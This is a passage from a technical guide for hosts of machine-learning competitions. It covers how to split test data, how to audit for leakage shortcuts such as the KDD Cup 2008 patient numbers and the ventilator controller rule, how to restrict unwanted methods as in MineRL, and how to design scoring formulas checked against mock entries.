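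Misleading feedback is easier to prevent. In both PhysioNet and BRIGHT, the leaderboard used only sources for which entrants already had labelled examples, so entrants could climb it by doing well on familiar sources. The 2018 radiological hosts put some new conditions in the public set and further new ones in the private set, so an entrant who climbed that leaderboard was at least getting better at handling unfamiliar runs. A medical host with 20 hospitals could likewise put ten in the training set, four in the public set and six in the private set. Entrants could then practise for unfamiliar hospitals by training on nine of their ten and testing on the tenth.

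It also helps if the private set includes some of the same conditions as the public set, as well as new ones. The public score then still predicts part of the result, and the host can tell overfitting from a failure to generalise to new conditions.

Anderson-Cook and colleagues recommend telling entrants plainly that the three sets differ. Otherwise, entrants will assume the data was divided at random and may choose a finely tuned method when a cautious one would do better. The host doesn't have to reveal which streets or hospitals are missing. The 2019 radiological rules explained the difference in three sentences without revealing anything about a particular run.

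Whether the sets should differ from one another depends on how the host will use the winning program. If it has to work in places that can't supply labelled data, the host should make the sets differ and accept the extra uncertainty, because a random division would only measure how well the program works in the places that supplied the training data. If each hospital will retrain the program on its own patients, or only one hospital will use it, testing on later patients from hospitals in the training data is fairer and more informative.

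### Test cases that a model has already seen

All these divisions rely on entrants learning only from the training set, but those who start from a large pre-trained model also use what it learned from other data. That data can include a hospital or disaster that is missing from the host's training set. BRIGHT's two disasters, for example, happened in 2025, and entrants could use any publicly available model.

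Escalante and colleagues advise hosts to look for data that machine-learning researchers have not yet used. If such data are scarce, they suggest using public data for the development leaderboard and saving the new data for the final ranking. This protects the final ranking, but models that have memorised the public data may score misleadingly well on the development leaderboard.

A host can rule out this kind of memorisation by creating the final test after entries close. In the Konwinski Prize, a Kaggle contest for AI programs that repair open-source software, entrants submitted finished programs by a March 2025 deadline. The hosts then tested the programs on bug reports filed after the deadline, so no model could have trained on those reports.

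This certainty leaves the host with less control over the test cases. Nobody can measure their difficulty before launch or promise how many there will be, and the new bugs may differ from the ones entrants practised on. The host should at least publish the rules for collecting and rejecting cases before the deadline, because a host who chose them afterwards could favour an entrant.

The AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize, also on Kaggle, instead uses unpublished problems written for the contest. Its hosts can check the answers and adjust the difficulty in advance. But a new problem may closely resemble one in a model's training data, and good problems are expensive, so these sets tend to be small. With 50 problems, a score of 60% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

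Both methods work best when entrants submit programs and the host runs them without internet access. If entrants instead download the questions and upload answers, they can paste the questions into a commercial AI service, whose owner may keep them. When the task is to fix a bug, a program with internet access might look up how somebody has since fixed it.

A host with a simulator is in the best position because they can fix the conditions for the private set before launch and generate the runs only after collecting the programs at the deadline.

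## Finding and removing shortcuts before launch

Entrants in a data competition can read everything the host sends them, including file names, file sizes and the order of the cases. Anderson-Cook and colleagues therefore advise hosts to treat entrants as adversaries who will use any information in the data, whether or not the host meant to share it.

Entrants can exploit a shortcut without cheating, or even noticing. Most of them train software to find whatever predicts the answer, whether that is a sign of plutonium or a quirk of the file format. Sculley and colleagues reviewed more than a decade of Kaggle competitions and found many such shortcuts in contests that careful, competent people had prepared.

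### What counts as leakage

*Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues, 2012) defines leakage as information about the answer that should not legitimately be available for predicting it. What is legitimate depends on how people will use the model. *Medical Data Mining* (Rosset, Perlich and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of a model that predicts illness from days off work. Sick people miss more work, but they miss it after falling ill, so the model would not help detect illness early. The remedy is to set a moment of decision for each case and remove everything recorded or updated after it.

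Finding and removing shortcuts can be hard. The same researchers tried to predict which companies would buy IBM products, and added the text of the companies' websites to their data. They had only the current websites, some of which named an IBM product because the company had already bought it. The researchers deleted the obvious words by hand but could not be sure they had caught every clue.

Most of the following examples come from Sculley and colleagues:

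| Source of the clue | Where it occurred | What entrants could use |
|---|---|---|
| File properties | A search for alien radio signals | The hosts processed the files one class at a time and left the timestamps on them |
| Order of cases | A contest on advertising fraud | Among events with the same timestamp, positive cases came after negative ones |
| Shuffling | A contest on predicting how long AI programs take to run | The hosts shuffled two subsets with the same random seed, so the order of one helped with the other |
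| Near-duplicates | The yearly data from M1, the first M competition | One series contained the hidden continuation of another |
| Collection | Images of skin lesions | Somebody had drawn a circle round the worrying ones |
| Simulation | The same search for alien signals | The code for the fake signals used less precise numbers than the real background |
| Publication elsewhere | A contest on predicting laboratory earthquakes | A research paper included a graph and summary statistics of the test data |

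The hosts of the search for alien signals had carefully matched the average and spread of the fake signals to those of the background, but the difference in numerical precision left tiny discrepancies in both. These were enough to separate the two classes.

### Patient numbers that predicted cancer

KDD Cup 2008, a contest organised by Siemens, asked entrants to find breast cancer in X-ray images. The training data covered 1,712 patients, 118 of whom had cancer. Software had marked suspicious spots in the images and described each one with 117 unexplained numbers. The winners describe what they found in *Breast Cancer Identification* (Perlich, Melville and colleagues, 2008). When they plotted the spots against the patients' identification numbers, the patients fell into groups with very different rates of cancer:

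| Patient number | Patients | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20,000 | 254 | 36% |
| 100,000 to 500,000 | 414 | 1% |
| 4,000,000 to 4,870,000 | 21 | 86% |
| Above 4,870,000 | 1,023 | 0% |

The same pattern held in the test data. The organisers later explained that they had combined data from different periods to get more cancer cases.

One task was to rank the spots by how likely they were to be cancerous, with a maximum possible score of 0.1. In the winners' own tests, adding the patient's group raised a simple model's score from 0.0834 to 0.0882. That gain was about the size of their lead in the task, which they won by 0.0933 to about 0.089. In the other task, entrants had to list as many healthy patients as possible without including anyone who had cancer. The winners' models typically made their first mistake after about 200 patients without the patient numbers, and after about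 1,100 with them. The winning list had 1,020 patients, far more than the next best.

Deleting the patient numbers would not have solved the problem. Perlich and colleagues took only the harmless spots and tested whether the 117 numbers could predict a patient's group. The AUROC was 0.865 for the lowest-numbered group and 0.75 for the highest, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The images probably differed between groups, perhaps because of how the machines were calibrated. Any reasonable program could therefore partly infer a patient's group, and with it the risk of cancer, so every entrant's score was probably too high.

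The same team won another medical contest that year, on pneumonia caught in hospital. The hosts had deleted the pneumonia diagnoses from patients' records, so any record that concerned a medical condition but listed none had to belong to a patient who had had pneumonia. Rosset and colleagues estimate that this clue alone gave an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.83 for the runner-up's whole entry and 0.88 for their own. One of their models improved from 0.80 to 0.88 when they treated the number of diagnoses as a category instead of a quantity, because it could then single out records with none. An entrant could easily have made that change without knowing why it helped.

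### The ventilator's control rule

In 2021 Google Brain ran a Kaggle contest on ventilators, the machines that breathe for sedated patients. Entrants had to predict the air pressure in an artificial lung from the recorded settings of the ventilator's valves. *Ventilator pressure prediction using recurrent neural network* (2024) reports 75,450 training breaths and 50,300 test breaths. *Machine Learning for Mechanical Ventilation Control* (2021) describes the wider aim of the research behind the contest, which was to learn a simulator of the lung from data, then use it to train a better controller than the hand-tuned kind that has been standard for decades.

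A hand-tuned controller produced the competition's data. This kind of controller compares the pressure with a target and adjusts the valve to close the gap. Suppose it opens the valve 5% for every unit the pressure is below the target. If the valve is 20% open, the pressure must be four units below the target. Anyone who knows the rule and the target can therefore work out the pressure from the valve setting, without knowing anything about lungs.

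The real rule was more complicated, but the winners recovered it. Slides by a Japanese student society, Keio Computer Society's *Kaggle上位者解法紹介* (2021), report that the winners' calculated pressures matched the measured ones on 66% of the data. The best average error on the leaderboard fell from about 0.12 a week before the deadline to about 0.05 by the end. According to callmeBalloch's *Part of 1st place solution (Simple LSTM) of Google-Brain-Ventilator competition*, the winners' best neural network had scored only 0.1209 by itself. An entry with no error on 66% of the data and an average error of 0.12 on the rest would score about 0.04, so the recovered rule is enough to explain the improvement.

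*Key takeaways from Kaggle's most recent time series competition* (Oguiza, 2021) calls this a "(legal) leak" and reports that at least three teams found it, including those that came first, second and fourth. The third-placed team did not use it and may have produced the most useful entry for the hosts, because the trick works only with the old controller, which the researchers wanted to replace. If the hosts had opened the valve at random in the test breaths, teams would have had no rule to recover.

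A team that finds a shortcut worth first place has good reason to keep it secret until the deadline. In the ventilator contest, which lasted about two months, the big improvements appeared only in the last week. That is a counterexample to Sculley and colleagues' argument that when thousands of teams take part, somebody quickly finds a leak and shares it.

### Replication, balance and randomisation

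Experimenters normally repeat each condition, use equal numbers of each kind of case, and put the cases in random order. The hosts of the 2018 radiological competition had to adapt all three practices because entrants were looking for clues in the data.

Replicating a condition, which means repeating it in several runs, lets the host measure how often an entry succeeds under it. But if entrants can recognise the replicates, they can combine them. Nine replicates of one scene contain nine times as many gamma rays from the source as a single run, but only three times as much random variation in the background. A source too faint to find in one run could be obvious in all nine together. A real search team gets only one pass, so the ability to combine runs would be useless in the field.

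The simulator's randomness already made each replicate slightly different. To make replicates look less alike, the hosts also varied where each run started and stopped, and therefore how long it lasted. They could change these freely because experts did not think they affected the difficulty.

Balancing the test data, for example by including each source in the same number of runs, makes it easier to compare how different factors affect success. But it also helps an entrant who guesses that the numbers are equal. Suppose a program reports plutonium in 300 test runs and the entrant suspects that each source appears in exactly 250. Dropping the 50 least certain reports would probably raise the score, even though the program is no better at finding plutonium.

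To prevent this, Anderson-Cook and colleagues estimated the fewest runs needed to measure performance on one source adequately. They used that many runs for the easiest source and slightly more for each of the others. They also used different proportions of sources in the public and private test sets, so anything an entrant worked out about the public set could mislead them about the private one. The 2019 training set had equal numbers of runs for each source, which was harmless as long as the test set didn't.

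The hosts shuffled the test files, which helped hide which runs were private and which had a source. Random order usually protects an experiment against gradual changes, such as an instrument that drifts during the day, but a simulator doesn't drift. The hosts saw no reason to shuffle the training files, since entrants already had those answers and might find it easier to study each type of source together.

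### An audit before launch

None of these precautions shows that the data are free of other shortcuts. The host can test for those by trying to win without the intended capability:

1. **Use only the packaging.** Train a model to predict the answer from file names, identification numbers, position in the list, timestamps and file sizes. In KDD Cup 2008, ranking patients by number group alone would have given an AUROC of about 0.95, judging by the published figures.
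2. **Use only crude properties of the contents.** These include the average, the spread, the number of decimal places, the length of a recording and the shape of an image.
3. **Remove the real signal.** For the street data, the host could cut out the part of each run in which the source's gamma rays reach the detector, and cut a similar part from each empty run. For skin images, the host could blank out the lesion. A model that can still predict the answer must be using something else. Shuffling does the same job when the signal lies in the order of the data.
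4. **Predict where each case came from.** If the data have several sources, repeat Perlich and colleagues' test on the negative cases. Success is a warning when the sources also differ in how common the positive cases are.
5. **Search for duplicates.** Compare every test case with all the others and with the training set, allowing for small changes such as rescaling or added noise.
6. **Search the internet** for the data and for papers that describe them.
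7. **Pay an outside team to attack the data.** Give them exactly what entrants will receive, and reward them for high scores that don't need the intended capability.

For forecasting contests, free software can do part of the fifth step. Talagala (2024), in *tsdataleaks*, describes a program that takes the last few values of each training series and searches all the other series for a match. If it finds one, the values after the match may be the hidden answers. In the yearly data from M1, the program found seven matches, three of which would have helped an entrant. A host can do better by searching for the hidden values directly.

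The outside team needs time and should read everything the host has published about how the data was produced. The Keio slides link the winners' insight about the ventilator to the researchers' own paper, which had been public since February. A team that spent an afternoon looking only at the files would probably have missed that insight.

### What should stop a launch

The host should decide before the audit which results would stop the launch, because everybody will want to go ahead by the time the audit is finished.

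Any reliable link between the answer and a file's packaging (its name, its position in the dataset or how it was saved) should be enough to delay the launch, since renaming the files, shuffling them and saving them all again with the same program takes little work. The host needs to allow for chance when testing for such a link. With 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative cases, a model that is only guessing will have an AUROC between about 0.475 and 0.525 in 95% of tests, so a result of 0.56 would be a good reason to delay.

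Clues inside the data are harder to remove, and a small one may not justify starting again. The host can score a good baseline program with and without the clue, then compare the difference with the smallest gap that merits a prize. If the difference is at least that large, the clue could decide the winner, and the host should repair the data or drop the affected cases. The host should also hold the launch if the outside team uses a method that would fail in real use and still beats the best baseline that doesn't rely on shortcuts.

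A clue that will still be available in real use may be legitimate. Rosset and colleagues point out that even a patient number could be legitimate if it indicated a region where cancer really is more common, though they would prefer to give the program the region itself.

Some leaks appear only after launch. In an energy-forecasting contest, entrants discovered that anyone could download the data for a site that the hosts had thought was private. *The ASHRAE Great Energy Predictor III competition* (2020) reports that the hosts removed the site from the private test set, which they could do cleanly because they had other sites to score. A host can also announce a leak to everyone, which is fairer to entrants but still leaves a ranking based partly on the leak. Hosts can also make it a rule to inspect the top entries, as in *ESA-Ariel Data Challenge NeurIPS 2022* (2022), a contest on planets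 outside the solar system. Its hosts check whether either of the top two entries relies heavily on hard-coded elements due to test-set leakage.

### Entries that win by unwanted means

An entry can also win with clean data and within the rules but still disappoint the host, though the problem is sometimes minor. *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (2022) examined two Kaggle contests and found that entrants often used the unlabelled test cases when preparing their data, for instance by calculating averages over the training and test cases together. A host who objects can keep the test cases hidden and run the entrants' programs on them.

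The problem is more serious when the host wants a new kind of method and entrants can win with an old one. In the MineRL competitions, which began in 2019, entrants were asked to build programs that learn to find a diamond in the video game Minecraft. The hosts used this task to encourage general methods that learn quickly from limited practice and recordings of human players, and they feared that entrants would program the steps by hand instead.

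In the first round of the 2019 MineRL competition, entrants submitted trained programs. In the second round, the 13 best teams submitted only their training code, and the hosts used it to train each entry from scratch for six days. *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2020) explains that the hosts also changed the game's appearance and the available actions, and deleted any large file that might contain an already trained model. None of the top three teams from round one appears in the published top nine of round two. They may have broken the rules, dropped out or failed when the hosts retrained their programs.

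*Guaranteeing Reproducibility in Deep Learning Competitions* (2020) expected retraining to prevent hand-written strategies, but retraining only partly succeeded. All nine leading teams had shortened the list of possible actions, for example by removing those that human experts rarely used. Some entrants also wrote small routines that depended on knowing what particular items and actions meant.

The 2020 hosts therefore trained a neural network to turn the player's possessions and actions into lists of 64 unlabelled numbers, as Guss, Milani and colleagues describe in *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions* (2021). An entrant could no longer write "if you have wood, make planks", because nothing in the data identified wood or planks. The program still saw the game's picture, but had to learn the rest from experience. The hosts changed the encoding for round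 two, and the rules in *The MineRL 2020 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (2021) banned any attempt to get round it.

### A ban on one easy route

The Visual Inductive Priors challenges, held each year from 2020 to 2023, used simpler rules. Their hosts wanted programs that learn from few images by using prior knowledge, such as the fact that a bicycle is still a bicycle wherever it appears in the picture. They supplied small training sets, including one with 50 images for each of 1,000 kinds of object, and banned other data and models already trained on it.

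In *Data-Efficient Challenges in Visual Inductive Priors* (Bruintjes, Lengyel and colleagues, 2025), the hosts report that successful entries combined many models and relied heavily on augmentation, which means adding altered copies of the training images. The best image classifier combined five types of model. Only a few successful entries in any of the five tasks used a new method based on prior knowledge, and those entries also used these standard techniques.

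The hosts did get some of what they wanted. Augmentation is a way of using prior knowledge, since adding mirror images teaches the program that left and right don't matter. The winning image classifiers of 2021 and 2022 also used BlurPool, an existing technique that makes a program less sensitive to small shifts in an image. But the rules blocked only one shortcut, and entrants took the next easiest. Bruintjes and colleagues suspect that inventing a method was more work than adding another model. A limit on computing power or on the number of models would have made adding models harder.

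### What restrictions cost

MineRL limited computing power, and enforcing its restrictions took a lot of time and work. If all 13 teams in 2019 had used their full allowance of five entries, retraining would have taken 390 machine-days. The results came late, reviewing code by hand took longer than the hosts expected, and entrants asked many questions about what the rules allowed.

The effect on participation is less clear. The number of teams rose from 47 in 2019 to 95 in 2020, but the number of entries fell from 662 to 513. Guss and colleagues partly blame the pandemic. The task also seems to have become harder, as the average of the top three first-round scores fell from 44 to 15. Among the retrained entries, the winning score rose from 61.6 in 2019 to 72.5 in 2020, but the third-place score fell from 40.8 to 13.3.

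These restrictions also make a competition less realistic. Someone building a robot knows what its motors do and should use that knowledge. Guss and colleagues accept that for problems such as robotics and self-driving cars, a good solution may be more valuable than any general method it produces. Hiding meanings and banning standard techniques therefore suit a host who wants to learn about methods. A host who can't justify such strict rules for everyone can offer a separate award instead, as MineRL did in 2019. It gave research prizes to one team that learned only from human recordings and another that used none, although the second team finished ninth.

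The hosts of the radiological competition wanted a program that worked. They gave everyone the energy profile of each source, with and without shielding, so that people who had never worked with radiation could also use what physicists know about each isotope. Replacing the gamma-ray energies with unlabelled numbers would have kept entrants from using that knowledge.

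## Writing a score that rewards the intended capability

Even when the data contain no shortcuts, entrants will build whatever earns the most points. If the host wants a cautious alarm but awards many points for every source found, the winning program will probably raise too many alarms.

A host can write the score in five steps:

1. List the errors an entry can make and estimate what each would cost in real use.
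2. Choose a measure for each part of the answer.
3. Combine the measures into one number.
4. Score some mock entries, which are artificial entries with known faults, and see whether they come out in the right order.
5. Adjust the formula until they do, then publish it before the competition opens.

### What a false alarm costs

In the radiological search, an entry could miss a source, raise a false alarm, name the wrong type or give the wrong place. In 2018 a run with a source was worth up to one point, which the hosts divided among the three questions:

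score for a run with a source = w₁ × detection + w₂ × identification + w₃ × location, where w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 1

A correct "no source" answer on an empty run earned half a point. Anderson-Cook and colleagues explain that empty runs counted for less because they posed a simpler question. The hosts reversed this in 2019, when Topcoder told entrants that empty runs would count for more because a working detector must not raise too many false alarms.

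| Result | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Empty run, no alarm | 0.5 | 6p |
| Empty run, false alarm | 0 | −2p |
| Source found, named and located perfectly | 1 | 2p |
| Source missed | 0 | −2p |

Here p is a unit that the hosts chose so that total scores ran from 0 to 100.

These numbers determine how sure an entrant should be before reporting a source. Suppose a program puts the probability of a source in a run at q, and always gets the type and place right if there is one. Under the 2018 rules, reporting a source earns q points on average and reporting none earns 0.5 × (1 − q). Reporting is better when

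q > 0.5 × (1 − q), so q > 1/3

Under the 2019 rules, reporting a source earns 2q − 2(1 − q) units of p on average, and reporting none earns 6(1 − q) − 2q. Reporting is better when

4q > 8(1 − q), so q > 2/3

An entrant who thought there was a 50% chance of a source should therefore have reported one in 2018 but not in 2019. The 2019 threshold is even higher for a program that is unsure of the type. If it always gets the place right but the type wrong, it should report a source only when q is above 8/11, or 73%.

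The change could easily decide the winner. Take two imaginary programs and a test with 1,000 runs of each kind:

| | Eager program | Cautious program |
|---|---|---|
| Sources found | 800 | 720 |
| False alarms | 150 | 30 |
| Score under the 2018 rules, out of 100 | 81.7 | 80.3 |
| Score under the 2019 rules, out of 100 | 83.3 | 88.7 |

These might be the same program with its alarm threshold set at two different levels. In 2018, finding one more source offset two false alarms, but in 2019 it took two more sources to offset one.

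The 2019 reasoning is better, because the harm an error does has little to do with how hard the question was, but even the 2019 rules encouraged far more alarms than they seem to. If half the test runs have a source, a 2019 entrant should raise the alarm whenever the readings are more than twice as likely with a source as without one. In a city where only one run in 1,000 has a source, readings that just meet that threshold would leave the odds at about 500 to 1 against a source being present. An alarm would then make sense only if missing a source is at least 500 times as harmful as a false alarm. For the 2018 rules, the figure is about 2,000. Either ratio might be reasonable for plutonium, but hardly for a passerby who has just had a medical scan, and both scores treated all six types of source alike.

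The 2019 rules also defined a wrong location more carefully. An error of one second means 1 metre at the detector's slowest speed and 13.4 metres at its fastest, so Topcoder compared the error in distance, D, with the "standoff", which is how close the detector came to the source. A correct location earned p × cos(π/2 × D/standoff), which gives the full p for a perfect answer, 0.71p for an error of half the standoff, and almost nothing as the error approaches the standoff. An answer with a larger error lost 2p, the same as a miss, so an entrant gained nothing by correctly guessing that a source was somewhere on the street. The drawback is that an entry that named the right source could lose 3p by moving its answer a few centimetres past the limit.

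### Choosing a measure for each part

*Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to measures for image analysis, recommends starting from the problem when choosing measures. The host first decides whether the task is to label a whole image, label every pixel, find objects, or find objects and outline each one. The host then records the problem's other important properties in a "problem fingerprint" and uses it to identify a pool of suitable measures.

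The category matters because a measure that suits one problem can be useless for another. Suppose a brain scan shows one lesion of 1,000 pixels and another of 20, and an entry outlines the large one perfectly but misses the small one. The usual measure of overlap is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the entry's outlined area and the true lesion area, so the entry scores 0.99. That score is fair if the doctor wants to know the total volume of diseased tissue. But if the doctor wants to count the lesions, the entry has missed half of them, and the host should have used a measure of object detection.

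Other common measures have faults that a host can check for in the same way:

| Measure | Main fault |
|---|---|
| Share of cases answered correctly | An entry can ignore a rare class and still score well |
| Overlap of outlines | Missing five pixels costs a third of the mark on a ten-pixel object and almost nothing on a large one |
| Share of alarms that are genuine | It changes with the proportion of positive cases, so the test result will not hold in the field |
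| AUROC | It includes false-alarm rates that nobody would accept, and takes no account of where the entry sets its alarm |
| Average error | One disastrous case can outweigh many good ones |

It helps to ask how people will use a program's output. *Food for Thought* (Zhang and Le, 2023) describes a contest to match more than 350,000 supermarket products with a government nutrition database. Experts would review the winning program's matches, so the hosts asked for five suggestions per product, ranked by likelihood. One measure was how often the right match appeared among the five, and the other gave more credit the higher it was ranked. A program that always ranked the right match second would have saved the reviewers a lot of searching, but it would have received no credit if only first guesses counted.

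The competition platform sometimes limits the choice of scoring measure. In a Kaggle contest that ended in January 2023, 936 teams tried to detect continuous gravitational waves, very faint signals expected from spinning neutron stars. The hosts used AUROC, which they considered the most suitable measure Kaggle offered, according to *Learning to detect continuous gravitational waves* (Tenorio, Williams and colleagues, 2025). Kaggle could also build a custom measure, but *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin, 2020) warns that this might be quite expensive.

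No entry in the top ten was best at every false-alarm rate. These programs could realistically be used as a first filter that takes little compute, which has to discard most of the empty data while losing hardly any signals. Tenorio and colleagues therefore compared the entries again with each losing 2% of the signals. For moderately strong signals in real detector noise, the winner passed only about 0.1% of the empty samples. The fifth-placed team did about as well and beat the teams in second, third and fourth place, with the fourth-placed team passing about 3%.

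AUROC therefore ranked the right entry first, at least for signals of that strength, but the rest of its ranking was a poor guide for choosing a filter. A score based only on the 2% point would have been imprecise, because so few of the test set's 8,000 samples were signals of the relevant strength that the team could measure the share lost only to within one or two percentage points.

The Higgs boson challenge, held on Kaggle in 2014, illustrates the same trade-off. Entrants had to pick out simulated particle collisions that had produced a Higgs boson. The hosts used a measure based on the one physicists use to judge a discovery. If an entry's selection is expected to contain s genuine Higgs events and b others, its score is

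√(2 × [(s + b + 10) × ln(1 + s/(b + 10)) − s])

The hosts added the 10 to the usual formula because, without it, a tiny selection with almost no background could score far too high. For example, without the 10, a selection with s = 5 and b = 0.1 would score 5.5, beating one with s = 200 and b = 3,000, which would score 3.6. With the 10, the first score falls to 1.5 and the second hardly changes.

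The score was still noisy, probably because it depended heavily on the small part of the data that an entry selected. Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin report that the leader on the public test set fell to eighth on the private one. The leading entry's public score had a sharp peak at one selection size, but its private score had no such peak. Bootstrap tests showed that the winner's first place was secure, but second and third could have changed places. A host who chooses a measure because it is close to the real goal may need more test cases to get a stable ranking.

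### Adding, multiplying and setting minimum standards

The easiest way to combine the measures for each part is a weighted sum, as in 2018. Strength in one part can then make up for weakness in another. If that is unacceptable, the host can multiply the measures instead. An earlier supernova classification contest multiplied two measures, the share of the wanted type that an entry found and a measure of how pure its selection was, so an entry that failed completely at either scored zero.

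Entrants in a contest at NeurIPS 2024, a machine-learning conference, had to predict how air flows around an aerofoil, the cross-section of a wing, much faster than a conventional simulation can. *NeurIPS 2024 ML4CFD Competition* (Yagoubi, Danan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the score combined accuracy, speed, physics and performance in unfamiliar conditions. Accuracy and speed in familiar conditions made up 40% of the score, the accuracy of the predicted lift and drag made up 30%, and performance in unfamiliar conditions made up the other 30%. Speed counted for a quarter of the first and last parts, or 17.5% of the total.

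Each predicted quantity earned 0, 1 or 2 points, depending on two thresholds for the error. Speed earned marks on a logarithmic scale:

speed mark = log₁₀(number of times faster than the conventional solver) / log₁₀(10,000), up to a maximum of 1

The winner, which approximated the conventional solver, was 163 times faster and scored 84.7 out of 100. The solver, whose results served as the correct answers, would have scored 82.5, with full marks for everything except speed. Ranking the approximation higher makes sense for an engineer sifting through thousands of rough designs, but not for one checking the final wing.

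The third-placed entry was almost four times as fast as the winner, but this earned it only 2.5 extra points, less than the 3 points for moving up one grade of accuracy on a single quantity in familiar conditions. Yagoubi and colleagues accept that the ranking did not fully reflect the speed of the deep-learning entries.

The grades were coarse. In a worked example from an earlier edition, the threshold was 0.2, so a velocity error of 0.1996 earned a point and one of 0.209 earned nothing. Coarse grades can be useful because they give entrants no reason to polish a result that is already good enough. But they produce ties and make small differences near a threshold matter too much.

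A weighted sum can also reward entries that nobody would want. In the aerofoil contest, a program that instantly returned nonsense would have scored 17.5, almost exactly the tenth-placed entry's score. TrackML, a contest on reconstructing the paths of particles, avoided this by setting minimum standards. In the phase that combined accuracy with speed, an entry scored zero unless it was more than 50% accurate and took less than 600 seconds per collision. Only seven entrants scored above zero, and Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin list the minimum standards among the likely reasons, but the top three entries were all more than 90% accurate.

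Entrants may also look for ways round a minimum standard. In 2015 the Flavours of Physics contest asked 673 teams to recognise a particle decay that current theory practically rules out. The examples of the decay were simulated, but much of the background was real, so an entry could do well by telling simulated data from real data. To prevent this, the hosts required each entry to give similar results on simulated and real examples of a different, known decay. They also required that its output not depend on the particle's mass. Some of the top teams found a trick that passed both checks and gave them perfect scores, but made their programs useless to physicists. The hosts had expected something like this and had offered a separate prize for physicists to judge.

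A minimum standard works best when it measures the requirement directly. TrackML's time limit did this, because a program either finishes in time or doesn't. The checks in Flavours of Physics were statistical substitutes for a physicist's judgement, and passing them was easier than meeting the real requirement.

### Averaging scores or averaging ranks

The host must also decide how to combine results across cases. Wiesenfarth and colleagues describe the two usual methods. The more common one averages each entry's scores over all cases and then ranks the entries by their averages. The other ranks the entries on each case and then averages the ranks.

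The two methods can produce different winners:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Average score | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry A | 95 | 70 | 71 | 78.7 | 1.67 |
| Entry B | 60 | 74 | 75 | 69.7 | 1.33 |

Entrant A can have a higher average score than entrant B because of one excellent round, even if B won two rounds out of three. In a contest on steering an oil well while drilling it, a single round dominated the averages, and the entrant that came second on average score came first when the hosts compared ranks. *An interactive sequential-decision benchmark from geosteering* (2020) calls comparing ranks more objective and reports plans to use it in future.

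Ranks limit the effect of one freak result, but they also discard the size of each win, so they don't suit every competition. If B's 60 in the first round meant that its prediction would have put the drill in the wrong layer of rock, the host should want that result to count heavily.

Ranks also depend on who else takes part. Suppose entry A beats entry B on three cases out of five, so their average ranks are 1.4 and 1.6. A third entry then finishes last on those three cases and between B and A on the other two. A's average rank becomes 1.8 and B's stays at 1.6, so B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed. An entrant with a second account could submit such a third entry deliberately.

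Using the median instead of the mean also limits the effect of extreme results, and it can change the winner too. According to *ICON Challenge on Algorithm Selection* (2015), in a 2015 contest for programs that choose the best algorithm for a problem, a system called Zilla won on the mean but came second to ASAP_RF on the median. ASAP_RF came sixth when the hosts combined ranks.

Counting wins instead of averaging ranks does not change the order of the entries. *fev-bench* (2025), a forecasting benchmark, includes a short proof. If M entries compete and one of them has rank r on a case, it has beaten M − r of its M − 1 rivals, so its win rate on that case is 1 − (r − 1)/(M − 1). This relationship is linear, so it also holds for the averages over all cases, and a lower average rank always means a higher average win rate.

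The best method depends on what a big win or loss means in practice. If the scores are in units that matter, such as money or lives, the host should average them. If the cases have incompatible scales, or one case could outweigh the rest for no good reason, ranks are safer.

### Scoring mock entries before launch

The hosts of the 2018 radiological competition started with scoring weights that subject experts thought reflected its priorities. They then created mock entries with systematic errors. One was correct on every run except those with enriched uranium, and another was perfect except that its locations were off by one second. The hosts scored the mock entries, compared the ranking with the experts' opinion of which would be the better winner, and adjusted the weights.

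An invented example illustrates what this can reveal. A test has 100 runs with each of six sources and 600 empty runs, which count half. The host first gives detection, identification and location weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, then tries 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1:

| Mock entry, perfect except that it | Score with first weights | Score with second weights |
|---|---|---|
| misses all enriched uranium | 88.9 | 88.9 |
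| gets every location wrong by one second | 86.7 | 93.3 |
| names the wrong type every time | 73.3 | 70.0 |
| raises a false alarm on one empty run in five | 93.3 | 93.3 |

The first weights rank an entry that can't find uranium, a bomb material, above one whose locations are off by a second, assuming a one-second error earns no location marks. The second weights correct this. But the entry that misses uranium scores 88.9 under both, because a missed source loses all three marks whatever their weights. If the experts think 88.9 is too high, the host has to give uranium runs more weight. Counting them three times would reduce the score to 72.7.

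Every set of mock entries should include one that does nothing. Under the 2019 radiological rules, with equal numbers of empty runs and runs with a source, an entry that never reported a source would have scored 66.7 out of 100. A program that found half the sources, identified their types and locations perfectly, and raised a false alarm on a quarter of the empty runs would have scored the same. Those equal scores might be fair, but a sponsor who saw 66.7 on the leaderboard could easily think the program was worth something. The sepsis challenge avoided this confusion by giving zero for doing nothing.

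The most thorough published study of this kind was for PLAsTiCC, a 2018 astronomy contest. Entrants had to use changes in brightness to estimate the probability that an object in the sky, such as an exploding star, belonged to each class. The hosts wanted the winning entry to be useful to astronomers studying many different classes. Before launch, Malz, Hložek and colleagues invented eight mock classifiers, described in *The Photometric LSST Astronomical Time-series Classification Challenge (PLAsTiCC)* (2018). Among them, "tunnel vision" was perfect on one class and guessed at the rest, "cruise control" put everything in one class, and "subsuming" always mistook one class for another.

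They compared two measures. Log-loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the entry gave to the true class. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and the truth, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Lower is better for both. On the class affected by the fault, the results were:

| Mock classifier's behaviour on the class | Brier score | Log-loss |
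|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0 |
| Almost perfect | 0.042 | 0.225 |
| Noisy | 0.113 | 0.408 |
| Guesses evenly | 0.253 | 0.699 |
| Always mistakes it for another class, otherwise perfect | 1.0 | 18.4 |

Both measures ranked the faults in the same order. Log-loss penalized confident mistakes far more severely, and the 18.4 would have been infinite if the team had allowed probabilities of exactly zero. The team chose log-loss mainly because it has a clear meaning in terms of information.

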